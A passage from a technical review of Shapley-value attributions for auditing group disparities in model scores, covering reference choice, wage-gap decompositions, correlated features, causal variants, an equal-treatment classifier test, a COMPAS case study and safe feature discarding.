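Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both populations, yet the average output falls from 8.67 to 7.67. Shanbhag and colleagues use this example to argue that monitoring features one at a time can miss a change in outputs. The example also shows a limit of the direct comparison, which averages over all nine pairs of rows. This comparison assigns −0.5 to x, 0 to y and −0.5 to z, even though each feature has the same values in both populations. The populations differ in how the values of x and z are paired, and the method has to assign that difference to one of those features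 or split it between them.

Each feature's share depends on how the auditor matches target rows with reference rows. Matching rows that have the same x leaves x unchanged, so z gets the whole −1. Matching on z gives the whole −1 to x. Shanbhag and colleagues suggest matching rows by the rank of their outputs when the measure is the Wasserstein distance. For other measures, they see no natural choice except averaging over all possible matchings. Matching by output rank here also gives −0.5 to each feature.

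*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* proposes putting the features on a common scale, then matching people to minimize the total squared distance between their features. It proves that the matching can affect the shares only if the model is not additive. In the three-person example, every one-to-one matching has the same total distance, so the paper's rule for ties weights them equally and the shares are again −0.5 and −0.5. In larger samples, the closest matches will usually differ from the average over all pairs, so an auditor who uses them can get different shares from one who uses a pooled reference.

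In their case study, Shanbhag and colleagues simulated a model of engineers' salaries over three days. On the second day, a data error turned "Springfield" into "springfield", so the model treated everyone as living in the other, lower-paid town. With each feature on each day as a separate player, GroupShapley correctly assigned most of the change to location on the second day. A rival method trains a classifier to tell the changed data from the original, then checks which features the classifier used. It also found the error, but when the researchers made total years of experience drift at the same time, it attributed the change to experience, which hardly affects the predicted salary. GroupShapley did better because it measures the effect on the model's output. However, as in the salary simulation by Ghosh and colleagues, the salary formula is a weighted sum, so the choice of reference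 could not affect how a difference in averages is divided among the features.

### What economists learned from wage gaps

Labour economists have debated the same choice for decades in connection with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, applied it to men's and women's pay; the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had published a version in 1955. With one characteristic, average values x̄ and a wage return *b* in each group, the decomposition is

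gap = (x̄_A − x̄_B) b_B + x̄_A (b_A − b_B)

plus any difference in the intercepts. Economists call the first term the "explained" part and the second the "unexplained" part. The equation is exact, but so is the version that multiplies the difference in characteristics by b_A and the difference in returns by x̄_B.

In a numerical example from IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination*, men average 14 years of schooling and earn $2 for each year, while women average 12 years and earn $1 for each. The gap is $28 − $12 = $16. The two extra years of schooling explain $2 of the gap at women's rate of pay, leaving $14 unexplained, and $4 at men's rate, leaving $12.

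This is the lending example again, since the wage is a product of a rate and a number of years. If an employer used a single model that multiplied years of schooling by a rate depending on sex, Shapley values would add further splits:

| Method | Pay rate (sex) | Years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Oaxaca–Blinder, schooling at women's rate | 14 | 2 |
| Oaxaca–Blinder, schooling at men's rate | 12 | 4 |
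| Shapley values, men compared with women | 13 | 3 |
| Shapley values, reference a woman with no schooling | 7 | 9 |
| Shapley values, reference a woman with 20 years of schooling | 17 | −1 |

All five rows sum to 16. The direct comparison lies halfway between the two Oaxaca–Blinder results because it averages over the two orders in which rate and schooling can be switched. More generally, *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* proves that, for linear wage equations, its split reduces to an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition that uses the average of the two groups' returns. The last two rows matter more for an audit, because an employer that chose a person with no schooling as the reference could report that sex accounts for less than half of the gap, while comparing the actual men and women attributes more than four fifths of it to sex.

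Averaging the two orders gives a single number but can hide a disagreement between them. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* reports that, among 816 intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, a linear model attributed 2.1 points of this gap to differences in the patients' condition on admission. With men as the reference group, it attributed −0.7 points, so the same differences appeared to protect men slightly, although this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average, 0.7 points, does not show that the two estimates have opposite signs.

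The researchers repeated the comparison on 139 subsets of the patients. The explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 of them with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables. Most of these reversals were within the range of noise. At least one of the two conflicting estimates was significant at the 5 per cent level in only 2 of the reversals with linear regression and 19 of those with TabPFN. The more flexible models had more reversals on this dataset, so using a better-fitting model does not prevent them. The researchers advise analysts to report the results for both reference groups.

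The choice of reference category can also change a feature's share. *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, a survey by Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), splits an American gender pay gap using four industry categories. The regression measures pay in three of them relative to the fourth, which the analyst chooses to omit. Changing the omitted category nearly tripled the part of the gap attributed to women's under-representation in manufacturing. The total for differences in the industries where men and women work stayed at 0.017 (in log wages), but the total for differences in their industry returns changed from −0.092 to 0.014, and the intercept absorbed the difference. In an audit of one fixed linear model, both groups share the same intercept, so treating industry as a single feature removes the problem.

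Early researchers interpreted the unexplained part of the earnings gap as discrimination. In a later chapter, Oaxaca still separated the gap into "the effects of discrimination" and the effects of differences in productivity. Fortin and colleagues are more cautious. They show that the unexplained part can be estimated like a treatment effect, where the treatment is being paid under the other group's wage structure. This works if unobserved traits such as ability have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same observed characteristics. Yet they conclude that the results do not generally have a causal interpretation, for two reasons.

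Nobody can assign people a different sex or race as an experimenter assigns a treatment. The characteristics may also be consequences of group membership. If women accumulate less work experience because they expect worse pay, holding experience constant removes part of the effect that the analyst wanted to measure. In the survey's main example, the gap in log wages was 0.233. Differences in characteristics, valued at men's returns, explained 0.197 of it, and work experience alone explained 0.137. Only 0.036 was left unexplained, but this does not establish that employers treat women nearly equally, because the decomposition does not explain why women had less experience.

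The counterfactual is also a problem, because paying women according to men's current wage structure might change what employers pay men, and the observed wages would then no longer be the right comparison. IZA World of Labor concludes that decompositions are only accounting exercises based on correlations. Fortin and colleagues still find them useful for deciding what to investigate next, such as how men and women choose their occupations if occupation accounts for much of a pay gap.

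An auditor who explains a fixed model has the advantage of being able to change an input and observe the new output. The auditor can therefore directly measure how inputs affect the model's score, but not why the groups' inputs differ.

### Choosing and reporting the reference

Fortin and colleagues write that "there will be no right answer" to the choice of reference group and that the analyst has to pick a meaningful counterfactual. Merrick and Taly likewise treat an attribution as the answer to a contrastive question, namely why the model gave this output rather than the outputs it gave for the reference inputs. An auditor should therefore decide which question to answer before choosing the reference inputs.

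To explain why group A scores higher than group B, an audit should use members of A and B from the audited population as its reference inputs. The proportions of A and B don't matter, but the inputs from each group should be representative of that group. Last year's applicants or the model's training data will work only if each group's features have a similar distribution there. To explain why both groups fall short of a standard, such as the typical approved applicant, the audit should use that standard as the reference. Its report should then warn that a feature can receive part of the gap between the groups even if the groups do not differ on that feature.

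The auditor can check the shares by repeating the calculation with another defensible reference. Replacing A with B doesn't test them, because the sign flip guarantees the same shares. A reference from outside the two groups, or a different way of matching their members, can show how much of the split depends on interactions. If the shares barely change, the auditor can report them with more confidence. If a feature's share changes sign, the auditor should publish both results, as *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* recommends for wage decompositions. An audited company has an interest in the outcome, so the auditor should choose the main reference before seeing any shares.

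In their ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, Sarpong and Commey say a study should state which reference input it used or, if it used a set, which distribution the inputs came from and how many it drew. Their sample report on a credit-risk model lists 1,000 reference inputs from the training data. Other checklist items cover the exact output explained, how features are grouped and how missing features are treated.

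That would be enough to reproduce an individual explanation. For readers to check how a group gap was split among features, the report should also show how many references came from each group, whether any came from outside the groups compared, and how the auditor matched the references with the people audited.

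## Correlated features and indirect use of a protected attribute

A lender can delete sex from its model's inputs and still score men and women differently, because other inputs carry information about sex. Shapley values can account for such correlations in two ways. Both produce attributions that sum exactly to the model's output, but one can assign sex a share of the gap between men's and women's scores when the other assigns it none.

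### Two ways to fill in missing features

In the Shapley formula, v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. With a whole population as the reference, the remaining features, R, take their values from people in it. The two versions choose those people differently:

Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Observational: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's values in S, X_R for other people's values of the remaining features, and E for an average. The interventional version averages over everyone, while the observational version averages only over people who share the applicant's values in S. If S contains income and the applicant's income is high, the interventional version fills in postcodes from all applicants, and the observational version fills them in only from high earners. The two versions are sometimes called "marginal"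 and "conditional". They give the same result when the features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* compares them on the model f = x₁, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ that the model ignores. Both features are 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half. An applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 scores 1 and the average score is 0.5, so the difference to explain is 0.5.

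| Features known | Interventional value | Observational value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Everyone with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output, although changing x₂ in the program does not change the output. Averaged over the two orders, the interventional attributions are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the observational attributions are 0.25 each. Both pairs sum to 0.5.

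Let x₂ be sex, coded 1 for men. Men score 1 and women score 0, so the gap is 1. Interventional values assign all of it to x₁, and observational values assign half of it to sex.

An exact copy is the extreme case of correlation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed, mean-zero features. When the features are independent, the interventional and observational values are both 1, 2 and 3. When x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the interventional values stay the same, but the observational values for those two features become 2.4 and 2.6.

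Shapley's uniqueness theorem can't determine which version is right because, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, it applies to a game, and the two versions turn the same model into different games. In the observational game, x₂ is not a null player, because knowing it changes the expected output. So giving x₂ credit doesn't violate the null-player axiom, even though the model ignores x₂.

### Direct use and carried information

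Interventional values suit an auditor who wants to know whether the model's code uses a feature. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* defends them by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Changing one number doesn't change the others, so the remaining features should keep their ordinary distribution. The argument doesn't require knowledge of what causes what in the outside world, because the inputs cause the output by construction.

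Observational values suit an auditor who wants to know how much information a feature carries about the output. Sarpong and Commey recommend them for measuring predictive importance, and interventional values for debugging. They report that experts disagree about which to use by default, and that Aas, Jullum and Løland favour observational values in risk management because interventional ones test the model on combinations of features that never occur in real data.

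Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational values should depend on the application. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people from an American health survey to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was zero. Its observational value was nonzero when the researchers included it in the list of features to explain, and the other features' shares shrank. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could similarly reveal a model's implicit dependence on an excluded sensitive attribute, though they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find proxies for that attribute.

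Their other two experiments favour different versions. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value equals the drop in log-odds when that feature is set to its average.

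The other experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, and tried to recover the 40. Observational values recovered more of them at every position in the ranking, because they also gave credit to genes the model had not picked. That helps a biologist looking for causes in the patients, but a lender would object if the values gave credit to sex when its model did not use it.

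But the lender's objection has limits. In the copy example, replacing f = x₁ with f = x₂ changes nobody's score but moves the whole interventional share of the gap from x₁ to sex. A lender that wants a clean audit can therefore use the copy instead of sex. Observational values are the same for both models because they depend only on how the model scores combinations of features that occur in the population.

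### Objections to both versions

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22. Observational values require the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones, and with *d* features there are 2ᵈ sets. Estimating these distributions takes a lot of modelling unrelated to the model under audit.

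They also object that observational values depend on which features the auditor lists. Suppose a lender approves only men with a clean record. Half the applicants are men, half have a clean record, and sex and record are independent. The model outputs 1 for an approved man, and its average output is 1/4. Each applicant's title, Mr or Ms, exactly matches their sex.

| Features listed | Clean record | Sex | Title | Sum |
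|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record and sex | 3/8 | 3/8 | – | 3/4 |
| Record, sex and title | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/4 |

Listing title as a feature more than halves the attribution to sex. Sex and title together also get less than sex did alone, and the clean record gets more. The lender has not changed any decision, and both rows satisfy the sum rule. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could differ in this way.

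Treating sex and title as a single feature restores 3/8 for each side. This works when one feature exactly copies the other, but it is much less clear which features to group when income, postcode and job history each carry a little information about sex.

Another response is the method in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, which considers only orders in which causes come before their effects. A title that merely follows from sex therefore gets zero. According to Kumar and colleagues, the other attributions then stay as they were before the title was added, but in this example that depends on how the auditor weights the permitted orders. An equal average over the three orders with sex before title gives 5/12 to the record and 1/3 to sex, because sex now comes before the record in two of the three orders. Kumar and colleagues object that the method's results depend heavily on how much the auditor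 already knows about causes.

Their main objection to interventional values is that the calculation includes inputs such as men with the title Ms. The training data contained no such people, so the model's outputs for them are extrapolations, yet these outputs affect the attributions of real applicants. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, replies that users and regulators may legitimately want to know how a deployed model behaves on hypothetical cases, including impossible ones. This is a good answer for an auditor who wants to know what the code does, but not for one who wants to describe how the lender has treated its actual customers.

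Some of the paper's objections apply even when features are independent and the two versions agree. If a model multiplies two features that average zero, an input of (10, 0.1) gives an output of 1, and each feature gets 0.5 despite the hundredfold difference in size. The equal split is defensible, since setting either feature to its average would reduce the output to zero, but it doesn't show the effect of small changes. Adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by 1 per cent. In another example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², which averages 0. A person at x = 1 scores 2, so the feature gets an attribution of +2. The person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score, but 2 is already the maximum.

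Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood Shapley attributions but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested several versions of these attributions with analysts and found that the observational version significantly increased the analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy.

### Adding a causal graph

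Observational values treat all correlations alike, whatever produced them. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose we know only that an employee has a degree. Interventional values fill in age and seniority from all employees, which ignores that a degree helps people get promoted. Observational values fill in both from graduates, as if getting a degree could change someone's age.

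Do-Shapley values use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, to avoid both errors:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" means that the features in S are fixed from outside, which changes only the features that they cause. In the salary example, fixing the degree changes seniority but not age.

In the copy example, do-Shapley values depend on how the two features are causally related. If sex (x₂) causes x₁, fixing sex also fixes x₁, and each feature gets 0.25, as with observational values. If x₁ causes x₂, or if both have a common cause, fixing x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged, and x₁ gets the full 0.5, as with interventional values. For sex and a feature such as job history, the natural assumption is that sex is the cause. Do-Shapley values therefore attribute to sex the effects that pass through job history, but not correlations that arise in other ways.

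This approach depends on three assumptions. Parafita and colleagues require the auditor to know the causal graph, and they acknowledge that errors in it affect the results. The available data must also be sufficient to determine the effect of every intervention, which hidden common causes can prevent. Finally, every combination of feature values must have some chance of occurring. An exact copy violates this condition because nobody in the data has different values for x₁ and x₂.

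Earlier work needed a separate formula and separately trained models for each set of features. Parafita and colleagues train one causal model of the whole population and use it to simulate every intervention. In their synthetic test with known correct values, flexible causal models produced values close to the correct ones, but a linear causal model did not. Interventional values differed clearly from the correct ones, as expected when the features affect one another.

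Many sets of features have the same value. If education affects salary only through seniority, fixing both gives the same result as fixing seniority alone. Skipping these duplicates made the calculation about ten times as fast as computing every set, and twice as fast as storing results for reuse. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) go further and use the duplicates to compute exact values when the graph produces few distinct sets. They also prove that the auditor needs to check only whether the data can reveal the effect of fixing each feature alone, which takes 20 checks for 20 features instead of about a million.

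None of this shows the auditor which graph is correct. If an auditor draws an arrow from sex to income and a lender does not, they will compute different shares for sex, but both sets of shares will sum exactly to the same gap.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses causal knowledge for a different purpose, to remove misleading attributions that arise from correlations between features. In its example, a doctor uses blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast, and carbohydrates also raise glucose. A large breakfast makes diabetes a less likely explanation for a high reading, so observational Shapley values give breakfast a negative attribution, as though carbohydrates protected the patient. *cc-Shapley* sets the other features by intervention before measuring what one feature adds, which reduces breakfast's attribution to zero.

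That is the right answer about breakfast and diabetes, but it would mislead an auditor who asked whether a diagnostic model uses breakfast, because an accurate model has to use it to interpret the glucose reading. The method also violates the sum rule in this example. For a patient with a carbohydrate intake of 110, well above the average of 60, and a glucose reading of 130, the paper's formula for glucose implies that the probability of diabetes falls from 15 per cent before any measurement to almost zero. The observational attributions are −0.06 for glucose and −0.09 for breakfast, which account for the whole fall. The new method still gives glucose −0.06 but gives breakfast zero, so more than half of the fall is not attributed to any feature.

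### Testing all the attributions together

An auditor can check whether the attributions of the other features reveal a person's sex, instead of choosing how much credit sex should get. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to define equal treatment. Under this definition, a model treats groups equally if its attributions, taken together, are statistically independent of the protected attribute. Demographic parity, the usual standard of equal outcomes, requires only that the model's outputs be independent of that attribute.

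Equal treatment in this sense implies equal outcomes. If the list of attributions is independent of sex, then so is anything computed from it, including the total. By the sum rule, the model's output is this total plus the average output, so the output is also independent of sex.

The attributions have to be independent of the protected attribute as a set, not just one at a time. Suppose the first attribution is +1 or −1 with equal probability for everyone, and the second equals the first for women and is its opposite for men. Each attribution then has the same distribution in both groups, but women's totals are +2 or −2 and men's are always 0.

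The proof works for any method that obeys the sum rule, including the equal-split rule. That rule gives every feature the same number, so its attributions contain no more information than the output, and the new standard reduces to equal outcomes. Anything the test adds must therefore come from how a method divides the output, not from the exactness of the sum.

**Equal outcomes do not imply equal treatment.** The converse of the theorem fails because effects can cancel, as they did in the linear score with offsetting shares. In Mougan and colleagues' example, the model is x₁ + x₂, and the features take their values from two random quantities. A is spread evenly between −3 and −1, and B is normally distributed around 2. One group has x₁ = A and x₂ = B, and the other has x₁ = B and x₂ = A. Everyone's output is A + B, so both groups have the same distribution of outputs. But with the whole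 population as the reference, x₁ has an average attribution of −2 in the first group and +2 in the second, and the averages for x₂ are the reverse.

Mougan and colleagues subtract each group's own average instead. All the average attributions are then zero, and only the shapes of the distributions differ. The attributions for x₁ are spread evenly in one group and follow a bell curve in the other. Their conclusion that treatment is unequal still holds, but an auditor who compared only averages would miss the unequal treatment.

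Checking only whether the protected attribute's own attribution is zero is not enough either. The check works for a linear model with independent features, where Mougan and colleagues prove that the attribution is zero for everyone exactly when the output is independent of the attribute. With dependent features, it can fail for both versions of Shapley values. Suppose x₁ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the protected attribute is x₂ = x₁², and the model outputs x₁.

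The interventional value of x₂ is zero because the model does not use it. The observational value is half the average of x₁ among people with the same x₂, which is also zero because −1 and 1 cancel in the first group and −2 and 2 cancel in the second. But the outputs are ±1 in the first group and ±2 in the second, so a lender that approved scores above 1.5 would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

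**The classifier test.** To apply their definition, Mougan and colleagues divide the data into three parts. They train the model on the first and compute its attributions on the second. They then train another classifier, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", to predict the protected attribute from these attributions, leaving out any attribution to the attribute itself. They measure the inspector's AUC on the third part, which is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If the attributions are independent of the attribute, the AUC is 0.5 for any classifier, so a value significantly above 0.5 is evidence of unequal treatment.

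An AUC of 0.5 is weaker evidence of equal treatment, because the inspector may be too simple. The experiments use logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of attributions to separate the groups. In the cancelling example, subtracting each group's own average makes every such sum symmetric around zero in both groups. The AUC is exactly 0.5, and the inspector does not detect the difference that the example illustrates. With the whole population as the reference, the same inspector would separate the groups almost perfectly.

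The synthetic experiments use 10,000 simulated people and three features. Only x₃ is correlated with group membership, and the researchers increase that correlation from 0 to 1 in two scenarios.

| Inspector's input | Target depends on x₁, x₂ and x₃ | Target depends on x₁ and x₂ only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | AUC rises with the correlation | Stays near 0.5 |
| Model outputs | Rises, but less | Stays near 0.5 |
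| Features | Rises | Rises (false alarm) |

The attributions did best because they contain x₃ only to the extent that the model uses it. In the second scenario, the features still reveal group membership, but x₃ is of no use to the model. Neither scenario includes effects that cancel, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which attributions could find something that doesn't show in the outputs at all.

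Mougan and colleagues compared every pair of racial groups in income data from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, over 30 random divisions of the data. The inspector had higher AUCs with attributions than with outputs, and for some pairs the attributions revealed a difference that the outputs did not. Education contributed most to telling the groups apart, and weekly working hours contributed less. As the researchers acknowledge, higher AUCs are expected because adding up the attributions gives the output. Nobody knows the right answer for these data, so the higher AUCs cannot show that the extra detections are correct.

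*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis by Antonio Ferrara, one of the inspector's designers, states that better-than-chance prediction "proves that the model is treating groups differently". Whether it does depends on what counts as treatment. Suppose a lender scores everyone with the same formula, based only on income, and women earn less. Women's attributions for income will be lower, and the inspector will detect the difference even though the lender applies the same rule to everyone. This would identify income as a possible proxy for gender, but an auditor would need more evidence to establish disparate treatment in the legal sense.

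The thesis also contains a test designed for rankings that comes closer to answering the first auditor's question. It checks whether a ranking still depends on the protected attribute after accounting for legitimate features such as education.

The inspector's AUC does not measure how much a feature matters, either. Suppose a linear model gives weight β₃ to a feature that differs between groups. Reducing β₃ from 1 to 0.001 makes the feature's attributions a thousand times smaller and almost eliminates its effect on scores. But a classifier can rescale the attributions and separate the groups equally well, so the AUC need not fall. In Mougan and colleagues' formula for a linear inspector, the inspector's coefficient on such a feature is proportional to 1/β₃, so it grows as the model uses the feature less. An auditor can use the inspector to find the feature, but needs the feature's share of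 the gap to judge its importance.

### An audit of COMPAS

Watson's study applies interventional, observational and causal Shapley values to the same audit of COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants awaiting trial on their risk of reoffending. Judges in nine American states use it in bail decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against African Americans, but later analyses have not always confirmed this.

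The company that makes COMPAS has not published the tool's code or training data, so Watson trained a stand-in on ProPublica's records of about 12,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The stand-in is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that predicts COMPAS's violence scores from age, number of prior offences, whether the charge is a felony, race and sex. Watson audited this forest, not COMPAS itself. If COMPAS relies on facts that are correlated with race but missing from these records, the forest can use race in their place, so a non-zero attribution to race does not establish that COMPAS uses race.

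Watson explained the scores of the 264 defendants in the top 5 per cent for predicted risk. Of these, 94 per cent were African American, compared with 60 per cent of the whole dataset. The three kinds of value gave similar results when the reference was all defendants. Age and prior offences had the largest attributions, and race had a smaller but non-zero one. Race had a larger causal value than interventional value, because Watson assumed that race could affect the number of prior offences and the type of charge.

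Watson then changed the reference group to 356 defendants who were at most 33 years old, had at least one prior offence, and were still in the lower half for predicted risk. Only 48 per cent of them were African American. With interventional values, which Watson considers best suited to auditing a model, the gap between Black and white defendants' attributions for race became significantly larger (t = 3.874, p < 0.001). With observational and causal values, age and prior offences dominated the explanations. An auditor using the same forest and reference group could therefore report either stronger evidence of racial bias or a greater role for age and criminal record, depending on the type of values chosen.

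In an additive model, the choice of reference does not affect such gaps, so the larger gap suggests interactions between race and other features in the forest rather than more bias. The gap is also based on only about 16 defendants who were not African American, out of the 264 classed as high-risk.

Watson justifies the new reference by its usefulness to the person asking. In the paper's example, a 21-year-old Black defendant is deciding whether to sue. A lawsuit is worth 5 if the system is biased and −1 if it is not, so suing is worthwhile whenever the probability of bias is above one in six. The defendant initially puts that probability at one in two, and the advice is to sue with either reference group. Watson prefers the new one because the stronger evidence raises the expected reward, which may suit a litigant but not an independent auditor.

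## Whether a near-zero average means a feature is unused

Signed Shapley attributions average to zero for every feature when a population is its own reference, so a near-zero average is no evidence that a model ignores a feature. Practitioners therefore usually rely on the mean absolute attribution.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers for *Summarize with Caution* and found that all of them ranked features by this score somewhere in their work. The SHAP software uses this ranking by default. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent examples of scientists using it, including a study of ageing that picked out 20 of 48 medical variables. Most of these scientists used the ranking to decide what to examine further and were cautious about deleting features. Zheng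 and Raskutti (2026) point out in *MinShap* that selecting features by a cutoff on such scores generally has no formal guarantee.

A feature's average attribution can be near zero even if the model uses the feature heavily for a few people. Suppose a lender adds 0.5 to the risk score of one applicant in 1,000 because of nationality. The mean absolute attribution of nationality is then only about 0.001. In Okeson and colleagues' model of census incomes, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, the difference between a feature's largest and smallest attributions. The ranks differed because a few people had very large losses. The range suits an auditor looking for any use at all, although one faulty record can inflate it.

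Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a model can depend on a feature even when the feature's attribution is zero for everyone in the data, and its mean absolute attribution is therefore exactly zero.

### Zero for every applicant

They say that feature *i* can be discarded over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features get the same output:

aⱼ = bⱼ for all j ≠ i  ⟹  f(a) = f(b)

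In Yadav and colleagues' terms, the set contains no responsive pair. Whether a feature can be discarded depends on the set. If one feature exactly copies another in the real data, either can be discarded over that data, because two people who agree on the copy also agree on the original. Over a set where the two features sometimes differ, the model may need one of them.

The counterexample from Bhattacharjee and colleagues has two features, and all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The output changes with the first feature while the second stays fixed, so the first can't be discarded. Yet its interventional Shapley value is zero at every point on the ring. They found the example by dividing the plane into a grid and treating the output in each cell as an unknown. Because Shapley values are linear in these outputs, they could use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to make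 the outputs at two points on the ring as different as possible while keeping the attributions on the ring at zero.

A version with four equally common kinds of applicant is small enough to check by hand. The table gives the lender's score for each combination of features. Brackets mark combinations that no applicant has.

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | (0.8) | 0.4 | (0.8) |
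| x₁ = 0 | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | (0.2) | 0.6 | (0.2) |

Every real applicant's score is 0.5 + 0.1x₁, so x₁ alone predicts it. The applicant at (1, 0) scores 0.6, against an average of 0.5. If x₁ changes first, the method keeps x₁ = 1 and fills in x₂ from all applicants. Half of them have x₂ = 0, which gives 0.6, and the others give 0.2. The average is 0.4, so x₁ appears to lower the score by 0.1. If x₁ changes second, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The two effects cancel, so the method attributes the applicant's entire 0.1 above the average to x₂.

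The same happens in reverse at (−1, 0), and both attributions are zero for the other two kinds of applicant. The sum rule holds exactly for every applicant, but the mean absolute attribution is 0 for x₁, the feature that separates the real applicants' scores, and 0.05 for x₂.

The error comes from the scores in the corners of the table. No applicant falls there, so these scores affect no decision, but the Shapley calculation uses them to fill in missing features. A lender could set them to whatever values produce a clean audit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Slack and colleagues (2020) had already exploited such inputs to make an unfair model look fair. In a model that nobody has manipulated, exact cancellation for every person would be very unlikely. The counterexample shows that a zero average does not prove a feature is unused, but it does not show how often that inference fails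 in practice.

### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the SHAP software unchanged:

1. Arrange the data in a table with one row per person and one column per feature.
2. Shuffle each column independently of the others.
3. Compute the attributions for the shuffled rows, using those rows as the reference inputs too.
4. Average the sizes of each feature's attributions.

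Shuffling preserves the distribution of each feature but breaks the correlations between features, so the rows include combinations that no real person has. In the four-applicant example, about a quarter of the shuffled rows fall in the corners, where the attribution of x₁ has an absolute value of 0.2. The mean absolute attribution of x₁ therefore rises from 0 to 0.05, the same as for x₂.

Three theorems support the repair. The first, Theorem 6, covers exact zeros:

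φᵢ(x) = 0 for every x in the shuffled range  ⟺  f does not depend on feature *i* anywhere in that range

The shuffled range contains every combination of values that the features take separately. The theorem holds for real or shuffled reference inputs, but only if the attributions are zero throughout the shuffled range. When the researchers added this requirement to their linear program, the program no longer produced a counterexample.

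Theorem 11 covers small averages. Let *f* have *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, and let E* be an average over shuffled data. Then

E*|φᵢ| ≤ ε  ⟹  E*(f − g)² < d²ε for some function g that ignores feature *i*

So if the average attribution is small enough, another function can closely reproduce the model's outputs on shuffled data without using the feature.

Theorem 12 extends this to KernelSHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to a sample of feature sets. If the average KernelSHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε, the bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η is the difference between the averages from the finite sample and those KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. The bound holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates are not close to the true Shapley values.

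### Why the theorems hold

The proof begins with the Shapley value written as a difference, φᵢ = Aᵢf − Bᵢf. Aᵢf averages the model's expected output over sets of known features that include *i*, and Bᵢf averages it over sets that leave *i* out. Bᵢf cannot depend on the person's value of feature *i*, because it always uses values of *i* from the reference inputs instead. If φᵢ is zero everywhere, Aᵢf equals Bᵢf, so Aᵢf cannot depend on the person's value either.

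The last step is to show that *f* itself doesn't depend on feature *i*. When all the features are known, the expected output is *f*, which enters Aᵢf with a weight of 1/d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie algebra, the study of operations whose order can matter, to prove that the other terms cannot cancel this one. They can therefore recover *f* from Aᵢf without introducing any dependence on feature *i*. This step needs the whole shuffled range because Aᵢ mixes outputs from all of it. KernelSHAP's limit is also a weighted combination of expected outputs and has the properties the proof requires, so the same argument covers Theorem 12.

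There is a shorter route to the bound in Theorem 11, because shuffled features are independent. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, describe how a function of independent features splits into uncorrelated pieces f_S, one for each set of features S. These are the Harsanyi dividends from the proof of Shapley's theorem, so

φᵢ = Σ over S containing i of f_S / |S|

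The best approximation without feature *i* keeps all the pieces that do not contain it. Its mean squared error is the sum of the mean squares of the pieces it drops. The Shapley value contains those same pieces, each divided by at most *d*, so the error is at most d² × E*[φᵢ²]. When outputs lie between 0 and 1, no attribution is larger than 1 in size, so its square is at most its size, and the error is at most d²ε.

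### How small the average must be

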